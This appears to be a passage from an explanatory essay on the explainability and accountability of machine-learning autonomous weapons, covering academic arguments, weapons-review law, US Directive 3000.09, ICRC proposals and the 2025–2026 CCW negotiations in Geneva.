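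Selmonaj and colleagues reviewed explanation methods for simulated air combat in 2025 and treated the lack of explainability as an obstacle to military use. They divided the task among named tactics, while Dantas and colleagues confined a trained policy to one branch of a handwritten tree. Both designs show which part of the software was in control. None of these approaches gives a reason for a particular turn that an investigator could check the way the RAF board checked the Patriot's criteria.

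### A legal duty to explain

Article 36, a British advocacy organisation named after a treaty provision on new weapons, wants the law to require explanations of a weapon's decisions. Its paper *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* defines opacity as a barrier to understanding a system, and therefore to predicting outcomes and holding people accountable for them. The paper notes that civilian law already requires automated data processing to be explained, including to the people it harms. If a bank has to explain a refused loan, an army should arguably owe at least as much explanation to the family of someone its weapon has killed.

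The organisation expects a legal duty to rule out some ways of building weapons, give reviewers a standard to apply during development, and help courts judge how people used the weapons that remained legal. The first effect is the most important, because a manufacturer has little reason to give up a slightly more accurate but unreadable recogniser unless its competitors have to do the same.

The value of a legal requirement for explanations depends on which explanations satisfy it. A manufacturer could supply a heat map for every strike, but a map from a method like guided backpropagation would reveal almost nothing. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models that are readable from the start for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation added later cannot be completely faithful to the original model. That is realistic for a control policy with a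 few inputs, but nobody has found a readable tank detector that works as well as an unreadable one. Readability also does not prevent accidents by itself, since the Patriot had accidents even though its rules were readable.

### Measured reliability as an alternative

Others hold that people need to know how well a system works but don't need to understand its mechanism. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, with good reason, because experience and trials showed its effects. By the same reasoning, a navy could rely on the recogniser that sorts patrol boats from fishing boats at one harbour entrance, since it has been right in 9,990 of 10,000 tests there.

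Explanations can also do harm. In experiments that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An operator with a minute to decide might be better off with an accurate error rate than with a persuasive explanation.

Test results are weaker evidence for a weapon than for a drug, because an enemy has every reason to look for conditions that the testers left out. Retraining the system also makes its old error rate obsolete. After an accident, the record shows that something went wrong but not what to repair. Measured reliability is a reasonable basis for trusting a gun that fires only at fast objects over open sea, where testers can sample most of the relevant conditions. It is a much weaker basis for trusting a munition that searches a town, so the case for demanding an explanation is stronger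 there.

### Trained users and the handler model

Wood and Rebera doubt that a person who approves or supervises each step in a weapon's operation necessarily has control, since that person may understand too little, react too slowly or defer to the machine. They argue that people can still use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgment, sound character and a minimum knowledge of what the system does.

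Wood and Rebera argue that some reasons for restraint cannot be written down in advance. A recogniser may correctly identify an enemy soldier who can lawfully be attacked, and still miss a circumstance that would make an experienced officer hold fire. They reason that programmers would probably have put all such circumstances into the software already if they could be expressed as rules. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983, is a good example of the judgment they have in mind. They also treat judgment as a finite resource, which suggests that commanders should not use it up on hundreds of routine approvals.

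Petrov, however, had a few minutes and knew what a real first strike would look like. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition is reliable only where the surroundings are regular enough to learn and people receive feedback on their judgments. Users of a weapon that fails once in 10,000 missions get almost no feedback about its failures. They also have to exercise their judgment before activating an autonomous weapon, when the circumstance that calls for restraint may not yet exist. Wood and Rebera hold that many of the relevant traits cannot be measured, which would make it hard for an inspector to establish whether a crew has enough of them.

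Wood develops a related idea in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, which compares opaque systems to working dogs and their users to handlers. A handler cannot explain what a dog smells, but knows from long training together when to rely on it, when it is confused and where not to release it. The handler is also clearly responsible for releasing it. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and treats it as a starting point for thinking about training and responsibility.

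In this model, Wood also uses research by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to distinguish trust in performance, which concerns whether a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which concerns sincerity and ethics. A single reliability figure would hide this difference. A weapon that destroys every vehicle it finds performs reliably even if its software takes no account of nearby civilians. A weapon that often breaks off attacks because of a safeguard strikes less reliably, but there may be better reason to trust it morally.

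The comparison with dogs is weakest where autonomous weapons differ most from other machines. A handler usually stays close enough to call the dog back, but can't recall a drone that has no radio link. Dogs also change slowly, so a handler's experience with one remains useful, and they differ from one another, so one dog's mistakes aren't shared by the others. A software update can change a thousand drones overnight, and their handlers then know them less well than they think. The model would be more convincing if it required handlers to train again after every significant update, although that would cancel much of the benefit of fast retraining.

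### Weapons reviews and foreseeable effects

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains no general duty to explain how a weapon works, but it does require people to find out what a weapon will do. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges each member state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

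A lawyer reviewing a weapon with a trained recogniser needs test results from the conditions of expected use, and these apply only to one set of weights. With a rifle, the lawyer can examine one sample and expect the rest to behave the same way for years. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft discussed by a United Nations group of government experts in Geneva, calls for a further review when a modification has "a significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. Retraining might change very little or a great deal, so engineers have to test the new version to know whether the clause applies.

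States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish the results. The draft encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a reviewer examined the training data or read only the manufacturer's marketing material.

Other rules in Additional Protocol I apply to each attack. They prohibit using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and launching an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Planners must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Each of these rules requires foresight, but the ICRC stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly who or what it will strike, or when and where.

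Defenders of these weapons can answer that a gunner does not know where each artillery shell will land either. But the gunner knows the pattern, such as half the shells falling within 50 metres of the aiming point, and can use it to judge the danger to a nearby village. A munition that averages 1.2 mistakes an hour over farmland also has a known pattern, if testers measured it over similar farmland. The comparison fails if the tractors in the next district are a different shape, because people may not know that the shape affects the munition's mistakes.

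### Responsibility for an unexpected attack

Suppose a munition destroys a tractor and kills its driver because the recogniser labelled the tractor a tank. The commander followed the manual, the operator entered the correct area, the testers saw no failures in 300 trials and the developers used the best images they had. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness. Perhaps none of these people had any of the three, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

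Opacity widens the gap by making recklessness harder to prove. A prosecutor would need to show that someone knew of the danger and ignored it, which is impossible if nobody knew that the network could classify a tractor with a front loader as a tank. A log of the software version and the commander's choice of area can help by showing whether the commander stayed within the tested conditions.

The gap is narrower than it first appears. A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation even if no individual committed a crime. Human soldiers also make honest mistakes that are not crimes, and the crew that shot down the Tornado acted within their rules of engagement. Opacity adds the risk that every mistake will look like an honest one. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood proposes making the handler answerable for the outcome from the beginning.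 That gives investigators someone to hold responsible, but it may be unfair to blame a handler for a fault that even the developers could not have found.

The Geneva draft takes a similar position but does not specify who is responsible. It provides that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines" and requires states to have effective internal means of investigating incidents that may have been unlawful. It also calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces", which concern what an operator sees on a screen, not how the network reached its answer.

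### US Directive 3000.09

The most detailed national policy on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment when they choose the weapon, area and time, so the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

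The directive relies mainly on testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, in proportion to the possible consequences of a failure. This requires a form of explicability but leaves officials to decide how much explanation is enough.

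Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under-secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, joined by the under-secretary for research for the first and the under-secretary for acquisition for the second. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or expected surroundings can require a new approval if it fundamentally alters the risks.

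Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks, and that target only objects, do not need this approval. The exception is reasonable for a weapon like the Phalanx gun, which has a long record and a narrow task. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior approval in urgent military need, but not the legal review. A waiver is most likely in wartime, when new weapons have had the least testing. The directive's value also depends on the testers, and the Pentagon's operational test office has far fewer staff than before the 2025 cuts.

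### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC considers national policies and existing law insufficient. Its *Autonomous weapons* sets out its May 2021 recommendation that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects they cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In a statement after one of the Geneva experts' meetings, the ICRC said the ban would apply to any weapon that learns new targets while in use, and "perhaps" to every autonomous weapon controlled by machine learning.

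That "perhaps" leaves the scope of the ban open, which matters a great deal. If the ban covered all machine learning, it would rule out the propane-tank detector that Ukrainian officials described in Zaporizhzhia and the detector in the Swedish test, however narrow their missions. If it covered only weapons that keep changing in use, it would affect few known systems. The phrase "understand, predict and explain" is also demanding because a weapon would have to meet all three conditions. The harbour recogniser is predictable, but nobody can explain its answers, so a weapon built around it could fail the requirement. That would depend largely on whether the law required an explanation of the weapon's effects or of its internal workings.

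The organisation's other proposals depend less on such questions. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and protected once it returns to ordinary use, although it looks the same throughout. A tank is much less likely to change status. An inspector can also check such a restriction by reading the weapon's list of target classes, although the recogniser may still misidentify an object.

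### What the Geneva draft requires

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty's group of experts drafted possible rules between 2024 and 2026, and the wording on explanation changed repeatedly.

According to Article 36 (2025), the draft included "predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" in early 2025. By 18 December all four words had been removed. The 18 December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also calls for states to ensure, through testing and training, that commanders and operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The harbour recogniser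 could satisfy this version, since a user can anticipate what it will do without being able to explain it.

Two further provisions in the GGE on LAWS draft address opacity indirectly. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during use, without a person's intervention. The draft uses "should" for most of these measures, but not for the prohibition on unforeseeable effects.

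The missing words drew objections. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that participants in an online meeting in January noticed their absence. In March, Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asked for their return in its statement *Box IV* (2026). The July draft report restored them. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of the weapons. This went further than the December text because it applied to how a weapon works as well as to its effects.

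On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised version. In an automatic United Nations (2026) transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept certain terms in paragraph 39 as agreed legal language, and said he had added clarifications. He did not name the terms, though "explainability" fits that description. He had also changed the paragraph so that states would ensure only that people can understand the matter in question, not that they do, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The change in wording is small, but a state could meet the new standard with a manual that nobody has read. In another United Nations transcript from the session, Mexico welcomed the words on predictability, explainability and traceability as a basis for human control and accountability.

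The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's later remarks to a preparatory committee. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September and describes the result as "significantly watered down".

### The review conference of November 2026

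The CCW's members met in Geneva in November to decide what should follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that either supported negotiating a binding instrument or were only open to it.

The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Türkiye had taken a similar position in September, when its delegate insisted, according to a United Nations transcript, that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a few opponents were enough to block a treaty mandate.

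*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a highly critical account, describes how the wording changed over the final week of talks. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the proposal had become a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

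On Saturday 21 November the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the group must now write an instrument, where earlier it could only list possible elements of one, but any member can still prevent the result from becoming law.

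Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997. Most of the world's states joined it, but the United States and Russia did not.
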